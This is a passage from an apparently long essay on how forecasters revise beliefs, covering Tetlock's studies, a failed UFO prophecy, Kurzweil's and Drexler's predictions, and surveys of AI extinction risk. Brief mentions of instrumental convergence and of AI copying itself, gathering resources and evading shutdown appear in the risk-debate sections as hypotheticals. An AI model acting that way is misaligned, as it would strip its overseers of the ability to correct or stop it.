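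An explanation can survive because it doesn't depend on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has reasoned that firefighters must take risks to save people still has that thought when the two cases no longer count as evidence. It isn't foolish to give the thought some weight, but the students in the other group found it just as easy to explain why rash firefighters fail, so being able to explain a link is very little evidence that it exists. A forecaster who has written a vivid account of how AI will transform the economy by a certain year could try writing an equally vivid account of why it won't.

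Warning people about belief persistence can reduce it. When Ross and his colleagues told participants about the effect as well as the fake scores, most of the mistaken self-assessments disappeared.

These experiments are unusual in that all of the evidence turned out to be fake, so beliefs should have returned to where they started. Anderson and colleagues point out that it can be more irrational to drop a well-supported theory at the first challenge than to keep it. A failed forecast usually discredits only part of a forecaster's evidence, so we can't say that she has clung to her belief without knowing how much it should have changed.

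### How far political experts moved

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

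Years of experience made little difference to forecasters' accuracy, but thinking style did. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. He borrowed both labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

To measure belief persistence, Tetlock asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory. The theory gives a 90% chance that a government will fall, the rival theory gives 30%, and the government survives. Her trust in her theory should become

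(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of her theory, and her earlier answers imply that she should drop to 36% if her prediction fails. Tetlock found that foxes who got a surprise moved about 59% as far as their earlier answers implied they should, and hedgehogs 19%. A typical fox would therefore end up 54% sure of her theory, and a typical hedgehog 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a failure.

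Many experts also remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they actually had, which would leave them seeing less reason to correct their views.

Forecasters may be slow to revise partly because they settled on a story early. According to a transcript published by Edge (2015), John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, observed that the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was collapsing were new to the subject, and the veterans were slowest. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the firefighter results, since the veterans had had years to explain why East Germany was stable.

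### "It nearly happened" and other defences

CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three of the defences that Tetlock's experts used when they were wrong: the timing was off, the predicted outcome nearly happened, or they were unlucky. Others said that the conditions for their forecast hadn't been met. Hedgehogs used such defences more than foxes did. Any of these defences can be true, and each has to be checked in a different way.

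Someone who forecast in 1995 that Quebec would vote to leave Canada could fairly say that it nearly happened, because the separatists lost by about one percentage point. The vote count is evidence of a near miss that doesn't depend on the forecaster's theory. A claim that a revolution nearly happened is much less convincing when it rests on the forecaster's theory that the country was ripe for one. Experts tended to believe readily that their failed forecasts had almost been right, but to resist the suggestion that one of their successes had almost been a failure.

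The more confident a forecaster was about the date, the less she can defend a failed prediction by saying that only the timing was wrong. Suppose she is 60% sure of a theory that gives a new technology a 40% chance of arriving by the end of the year, and she thinks the chance is 5% if the theory is wrong. If the technology doesn't arrive, her trust in the theory should fall only to 49%. If the theory had given a 95% chance, her trust should fall to 7%. Repeated failures should lower her trust further even with the 40% forecast. If she makes that forecast three years running and it fails every time, she should be about 27% sure of her theory.

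A forecaster who excuses a failed prediction by saying its conditions weren't met should have stated those conditions beforehand. Von Foerster's doomsday paper stated its condition in the subtitle, so his defenders didn't have to invent one afterwards. A forecaster can't use this excuse for an all-things-considered forecast, which is already supposed to include the chance that wars, laws or changes of heart will intervene.

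Bad luck is the hardest defence to judge from a single case, since one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail. A longer record makes it easier to judge, because the chance of five such failures in a row is about 1 in 3,000 if the forecasts are independent.

A summary of a Tetlock talk from the Long Now Foundation (2007) notes that hedgehogs fare worse overall, especially in the long term, but occasionally get the farthest-out predictions right. This is partly to be expected, because when many people make extreme predictions, a few will come true by luck. Even so, people who work on transformative technology would be mistaken to ignore hedgehogs altogether when considering whether something unprecedented will happen.

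### The cult that didn't double down

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, made the much stronger claim that a failed prediction can strengthen belief. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers pretended to believe, joined the group and waited with it.

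No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now called newspapers, and their faith was stronger than ever. Festinger explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can ease this discomfort by persuading other people that the prophecy was true.

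Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this story with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* requires recruiting to have been rare before the failure and common after it. According to the book, apparently none of the fifty or more editors and publishers who received the group's first announcement printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken wrote in his notes of "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. Martin spent over an hour teaching her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December, which the book counts as part of a quiet period. It counts the hour and a half she spent teaching an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, after a first rescue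 had failed to arrive, as energetic recruiting.

The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers thought Riecken had special spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. When he came back and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message that the book made famous. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. The researchers and their assistants made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, so nobody can say what the believers would have done without them.

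Kelly also argues persuasively that the belief didn't last. The group broke up, and Martin doesn't defend the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. His claim that she recanted is weaker. She told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. They were quietly changing the prediction without admitting that it was wrong. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened, and he thought Kelly's focus on recruiting was too narrow.

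Studies of other groups mostly fail to support the book too. Kelly cites research on Jehovah's Witnesses in which recruiting fell after failed predictions, and a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. In a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) argues that scholars overestimated how often such groups survive because the ones that collapse leave nobody to study. The most common outcome he found was that the group ended, though groups that based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

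The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on the case of Martin's group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence of the theory co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, points to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later reported a stronger belief in his divinity. But a large replication in 2024 gave mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the view they had argued, as the theory predicts, but giving them more choice about writing it didn't increase the shift. Defenders reply that even the people with little choice felt fairly free to refuse.

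Some people strengthen a belief when they meet evidence against it, but we have no good reason to expect this whenever a prophecy fails. More often, people give up the date and keep the larger outlook. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a forecaster is defending her forecast honestly by comparing her to a doomsday cult.

A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's paper, suggested that Festinger's team might be a better example of the theory than Martin was, because their prediction failed and they then won converts to it. But if Kelly is right that the team knew their account was false, they were being dishonest rather than persisting in a belief.

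### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

When technology forecasts fail, the forecaster often goes through a list of old predictions and decides which ones came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting that people will merge with superhuman machines, described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total, with 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

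Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they rated about half true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half false.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a prediction came true. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. The fastest machine at the end of that year reached less than a tenth of that speed. Kurzweil replied that Google's whole network of computers was in effect a supercomputer and was fast enough. That may be true, but few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way.

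A better defence would have been that he was right about the trend but his date was about four years too early, since a single machine passed the predicted speed in 2013. He would have had to count the prediction as wrong, but readers would have learned something useful about his other dates. Instead, he redefined "supercomputer" so that he could count the prediction as correct, and readers didn't get that information.

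The volunteers were imperfect judges too, because vague predictions are hard for anyone to grade. About half right is also a respectable score for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. Forecasters can grade themselves harshly, as the *AI 2027* team did when it judged that progress in 2025 had fallen behind its scenario. Self-scoring is riskiest when a prediction is loosely worded, because the forecaster relies on her memory of what she meant and may sincerely remember meaning something that came true.

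### Drexler and the runaway machines

The engineer Eric Drexler revised a frightening scenario before anything had happened to test it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours:

2^36 ≈ 69 billion

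With unlimited raw materials, the self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth within two days. Drexler warned that such machines might destroy all life if they escaped and could live off the natural world. People called this outcome "grey goo", and for many it became the main thing they knew about nanotechnology.

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which withdrew the emphasis on this scenario. They argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Tiny tools fixed inside a factory could make more factory equipment, so production could still grow exponentially. These tools would depend on special ingredients and outside instructions and couldn't work on their own. A machine that could consume a forest would be very hard to design and useless to a manufacturer, so nobody was likely to make one by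 accident. Someone might still make one on purpose, but Phoenix and Drexler thought that other deliberate misuse, such as new weapons, deserved more attention.

Drexler had a motive for saying this, because the grey goo story was embarrassing a field he wanted to succeed. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. But he and Phoenix gave a reason that other engineers could check. Drexler had already described factory-style systems in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, so he hadn't made up the design to escape the criticism. They also didn't claim that the 1986 scenario was impossible or that he had never meant it.

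The revision still assumed that molecular manufacturing is feasible, a large assumption that the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had attacked. The 2004 paper may have reassured readers about grey goo, but it gave them no new reason to believe that the factories could be built.

### Telling a revision from an excuse

Suppose the delivery-robot analyst publishes her rule that the number of robots doubles every six months. The city's 1,000 robots should then become 16,000 in two years, and she writes that she will drop the rule if there are fewer than 5,000 by that time. Two years later there are 4,000, because the council has capped permits.

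The forecaster had named a permit cap in her notes as the most likely reason the rule would fail, so she didn't invent the explanation afterwards. The council's decision is also public, which gives her evidence besides the disappointing count. But the forecast still failed, because the rule was supposed to predict the number of robots in this city and no longer does. An honest revision would be to drop the rule, as she promised, and perhaps publish a new forecast of what will happen within a year if the council lifts the cap.

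If she said instead that the city "wasn't ready" for robots, nobody could show she was wrong. She could use the same excuse for a count of 4,000, 400 or none, and use it again in two years. She would also have no reason to trust her rule less.

Publishing a forecast mainly keeps the forecaster and her readers from misremembering it. Stating a test in advance keeps her from changing the standard afterward, although she can still choose a bad test. If she had promised to abandon her rule for any count below 15,000, a count of 14,000 would have meant giving up a rule that was working well. She should then break the promise openly, explain why the threshold was too strict, and accept that readers will be suspicious, rather than keep a silly promise or pretend she never made it.

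A reason found after the deadline can also be a good one. If the analyst discovers that the council counted only robots on main roads, she should correct the count even though she never listed this possibility. To avoid looking for mistakes only when her forecast fails, she could have someone with no stake in it check every count, including those that match her prediction.

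## Does argument bring believers and doubters closer together?

Forecasters can also ask people who disagree with them to check their work. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and argue about them. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

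### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with people of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued again and submitted new forecasts. Prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason both to persuade and to listen. But no prize could depend on whether humanity dies out by 2100, so money was a weaker incentive on the longest-range questions.

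*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views in four months. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe, which doesn't require everyone to die, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

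Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that one reason was that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. The Institute ran a second study partly to test this.

### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second study, which took place in April and May 2023 with only 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were recommended by people who shared that concern. The Institute expected them to give extinction more than a 10% chance.

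For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants wrote forecasts, debated online and held one-on-one video calls with opponents, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

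Even this small convergence had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had rethought how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

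The participants understood each other's arguments. When asked for the best arguments on both sides, each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Concerned participants could explain why killing every person is so hard. So Alexander's objection doesn't account for the disagreement between these participants. However, the Institute had picked people whose views were far apart, and they may have been harder to persuade than most.

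Such results also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with a rival. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### What each side said would change its mind

Participants also looked for cruxes, which here means events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median chance that an event will happen, and its median risk of an AI catastrophe if it does. (Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.)

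| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
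| A panel agrees on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The concerned participant would go up to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't, while the sceptic would stay near 0.2% either way. The concerned participant estimated a 31.5% chance of that finding and the sceptic estimated 15%, so the researchers used a compromise of about 22%. At that probability, the 22.7-point gap should shrink by about one point, or 5%, once both know the answer.

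The gap shrinks on average only because the two disagree about what the testers will find. If the concerned participant is right that the chance is 31.5%, her average estimate afterwards will still be 22.9%, since a forecaster can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction. If the chance is actually 22%, good news is more likely than she thinks, and her average falls to 21.9%. Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect its outcome to bring them closer, however much it matters to either of them.

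Neither group expected better AI to change its estimate of the risk much. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. The sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and 24% if it didn't. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems, but by these estimates that should hardly change either group's mind.

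For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Of the nine sceptics who considered whether alignment researchers would change their minds, seven said that such a change wouldn't affect their own estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues favour a more charitable reading of this than tribalism. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes her mind, she has probably seen evidence that would persuade you too, but you can't infer this about someone whose reasoning you already think is bad.

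We shouldn't rely too heavily on these answers, because people don't seem to know very well what would change their minds. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that the two deadly events would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies wouldn't affect them much, yet political attention to AI was the most common reason they gave for the changes they actually made.

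### Expecting powerful AI but not explosive growth

The two groups almost completely agreed on how likely powerful AI is to arrive by 2100, though outsiders might expect them to disagree. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

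The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about AI's effects. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave a 2% chance. The highest probability from any sceptic was no higher than the lowest from the concerned group. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

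The sceptics had several reasons for doubting the growth while accepting the AI. A few important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. Both reasons resemble Nordhaus's point that whatever computers can't replace will hold growth back. Companies or governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, and the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance.

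These reasons support some doubt about explosive growth, but 2% is very low. The sceptics' 90% was for 2100, so suppose they gave powerful AI only a 45% chance of arriving by 2070. Even then, 2% would mean that powerful AI, if it arrived by then, had less than a one in twenty chance of producing a single year of 15% growth by that date. The sceptics would need to be nearly sure that the remaining obstacles would last, and a list of possible obstacles doesn't establish that.

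Even an economic boom wouldn't have settled the argument about risk. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them think a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought an economy growing this fast must have its AI under control, while others took the growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable.

### Did the better forecasters worry more?

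By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

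| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are not independent, so multiplying the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. Counted as a single observation, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

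The experts were too optimistic about other technologies, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was about 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was about 32 times too high. So the experts' success on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting technology to move fast.

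The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the settled questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant, because the test had only 38 questions and participants' scores were close together. Simple rules, such as extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Still, neither believers nor doubters can cite the tournament to show that the better forecasters agreed with them.

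The Institute has since been surveying experts and superforecasters repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026.

Superforecasters no longer appear less worried than experts on every question about AI's dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62%. This isn't evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about extinction, because someone can expect a disaster of that size and still think AI has almost no chance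 of killing everyone. The published results for much larger catastrophes cover only the experts. The median expert sees a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

### Would the doubters worry if they read more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. About two thirds were academics, and ten were AI safety researchers. The respondents' answers fell into two loose clusters. Some thought of future AI as a tool that people could switch off, and others thought of it as an agent that would want to protect itself.

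Respondents agreed more than these descriptions suggest. About 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time. But 43% also thought that people generally overstate these risks, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

Many respondents knew little about the arguments. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, so Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

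Differences in familiarity probably account for only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between familiarity and people's answers was −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may exist because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the 2023 study, sceptics who had spent weeks on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence hardly changed their minds.

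Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each person one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. With 87 people reaching the last part of the survey, roughly 22 per reading, he could easily have missed a modest effect. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, so his percentages may not hold for the whole field.

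### Why the gap stayed open

Everyone in the 2023 study agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years in a world that usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, so to them the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something much smarter. Moving from the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% requires a Bayes factor of about 200, and people who already know each other's arguments won't get that from a conversation.

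Different starting points also affected how they used long arguments. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for everyone to die, and concerned participants listed the things that must go right for anyone to live. Suppose extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%. Now suppose survival requires three safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding:

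1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

These invented numbers come close to both groups' starting medians. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which is probably wrong. An AI that could manage one of the five steps would be more likely to manage the next, so the true risk is above 0.1%. Likewise, the true risk is below 27% because a society careful enough to get one safeguard right would be more likely to get the others right. Arguing about how the steps depend on each other might therefore bring the sides closer together than arguing about each step separately.

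The sceptics distrusted such chains in general, much as Karnofsky does when he prefers cluster thinking to sequence thinking. That is a good reason not to accept the concerned group's 20%, but a poor one for staying near 0.1%, which is also a confident claim about the distant future. A sceptic who thought there was even a 5% chance that the other side had the better estimate should have ended up at about 1%:

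0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

Someone who moves from 0.10% to 0.12% is giving the other side's view a weight of about one in a thousand. This small shift is the study's best evidence of stubbornness. The sceptics could reply that the concerned participants came largely from one intellectual community, so their agreement with one another was weak evidence. That might justify a weight of 5% instead of 50%, but hardly one in a thousand. The concerned group moved toward the other side more readily, though mostly because of the news.

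Some of the lack of movement was unavoidable, because an honest forecaster with a very low estimate can't expect to raise it much. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can't see more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Nearly any question will therefore seem unimportant to her when she averages over the possible answers, even if one of them would alarm her.

The sceptics also expected most of the danger to come later. The researchers asked about a wider set of disasters, including AI killing half of humanity or making life miserable for those who remain:

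| When one of these disasters first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.) Over a thousand years, the concerned participants put the total risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. A decade without an AI disaster would therefore teach them less than it might seem. If AI has done nothing terrible by 2030, the concerned participants should relax a little, but the sceptics will have seen only what they expected, since they place nearly all of the risk later.

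## Do extraordinary beliefs about the future discourage action on catastrophic risks?

Someone who believes that AI could end civilisation within a few years might devote themselves to preventing it, or might decide there is no point in trying. The belief could also lead people to neglect other dangers, either because AI takes up their attention or because they expect it to solve those problems soon.

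Suppose four people read the same forecast that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2028. A student becomes fatalistic. She decides that nobody can stop it and loses interest in politics. An engineer who works on low-carbon cement becomes complacent. He assumes that AI will soon invent something better, so he takes an easier job. A donor moves all her money from malaria nets to AI safety and neglects a danger she used to care about. A civil servant feels the urgency and starts drafting emergency rules for AI companies.

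### Pessimism without fatalism

The benefit of acting depends on how much the action lowers the risk:

benefit = (risk without the action − risk with it) × harm

A fatalist thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally high whether or not anyone acts, and a complacent person thinks it is equally low, so neither has a reason to act.

A pessimist who isn't a fatalist still has something to gain. Suppose an action would halve the odds of a catastrophe. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% risk means odds of one to one.) The gain depends on the starting risk:

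| Risk without the action | Risk with it | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 |

There is a little logic in despair, because acting does the most good when the outcome is uncertain. Someone whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from 50% to 99% should expect the same effort to achieve less. But with just over 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point saves more than 80 million lives on average, which very few other projects could do.

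The sociologist James Hughes, in a 2008 chapter called *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, compares hopes and fears about technology with millennialism, the expectation that a perfect age will replace the present world. Premillennial Christians expect everything to get worse before Christ returns and that age begins, which leaves people little to do except be ready. Postmillennial Christians expect people to build the better age before Christ returns, which gives them a reason to reform society. Hughes warns that secular versions of these beliefs can also lead to fatalism or excessive optimism. His comparison helps us spot these patterns but not estimate how common they are.

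The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an account that is easier to test, the extended parallel process model. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, people weigh how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them against two beliefs about the recommended action: that it would work (response efficacy) and that they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When the threat is high, people try to control the danger if both kinds of efficacy are also high, for example by getting vaccinated, but try to control their fear if efficacy is low. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* reports that people controlling their fear may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

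Few people can do much about superintelligence by themselves, whereas most can get a vaccine in an afternoon. Witte's model therefore predicts that an alarming AI forecast, published without advice on what to do, will make many readers avoid the subject. The same forecast could move a senator or an engineer at an AI company to act, because they have more influence.

### How people who expect the end respond to global risks

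Psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada when and how they thought the world would end, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The preprint, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, reports that 2,079 of them took part in six pilot studies. The researchers tested how these beliefs relate to responses to danger only in their main survey of 1,409 Americans, 28.9% of whom agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

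Participants first answered questions about how near the end of the world was, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the paper's list of extreme actions: spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

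| People who believed this more strongly | Tended to |
|---|---|
| The end is near | See risks as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Humans will cause the end | See risks as more severe |
| A divine force will cause the end | Support extreme action less |
| They have some control over the end | Support drastic intervention more |
| The end will be a good thing | Tolerate more risk, but also support extreme action more |

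Most of these results come from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), and the one about control comes from UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* Petrova links belief in human causes only to seeing risks as more severe, while UBC Psychology also links it to support for extreme action.

Overall, people who expected the world to end soon tended to want to do more about global risks. UC Irvine notes that this challenges earlier research in which believers in an apocalypse cared less about the future. Signs of fatalism were clearest among people who expected the end to have a divine cause. Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that these people were unwilling to take costly action to prevent risks such as climate change.

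StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought a risk was, and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.4. The researchers found that neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism did not explain the patterns.

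These are still correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who already thinks climate change is terrible has a good reason to believe both that the end is near and that governments should spend heavily to prevent it. Support for martial law in a survey is also a strange measure of willingness to prevent a catastrophe, because respondents give up nothing by expressing it and martial law wouldn't do much about a pandemic or a badly designed AI.

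The result about a good ending is puzzling because we'd expect complacent people to tolerate more risk, but not to support extreme action. The researchers have no explanation for the combination. Billet suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia and think they have a part in bringing it about can bear threats that distress others. That might explain why they tolerate more risk, and perhaps also why they want to act.

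A survey that measured pessimism differently found the opposite relationship with action. On the blog of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, doctoral student Avery Goods describes asking 2,053 Americans in April 2024 how dark the future looked and how possible it would be to overcome the country's problems. The most pessimistic third were about 10% less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election than the rest. Pessimists were also less likely to attend rallies, donate, volunteer or talk to others about voting. Pessimism predicted this kind of participation about as strongly as income did, though in the opposite direction.

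Goods's scale combines the belief that the future is bleak with the belief that it is uncontrollable, whereas Billet measured nearness and control separately. Both surveys therefore fit Witte's model, in which a threat discourages people mainly when they think they can't do anything about it. But Goods also found only a correlation. Feeling ignored by politicians may lead people both to expect the worst and not to vote.

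### Does frightening people get them to act?

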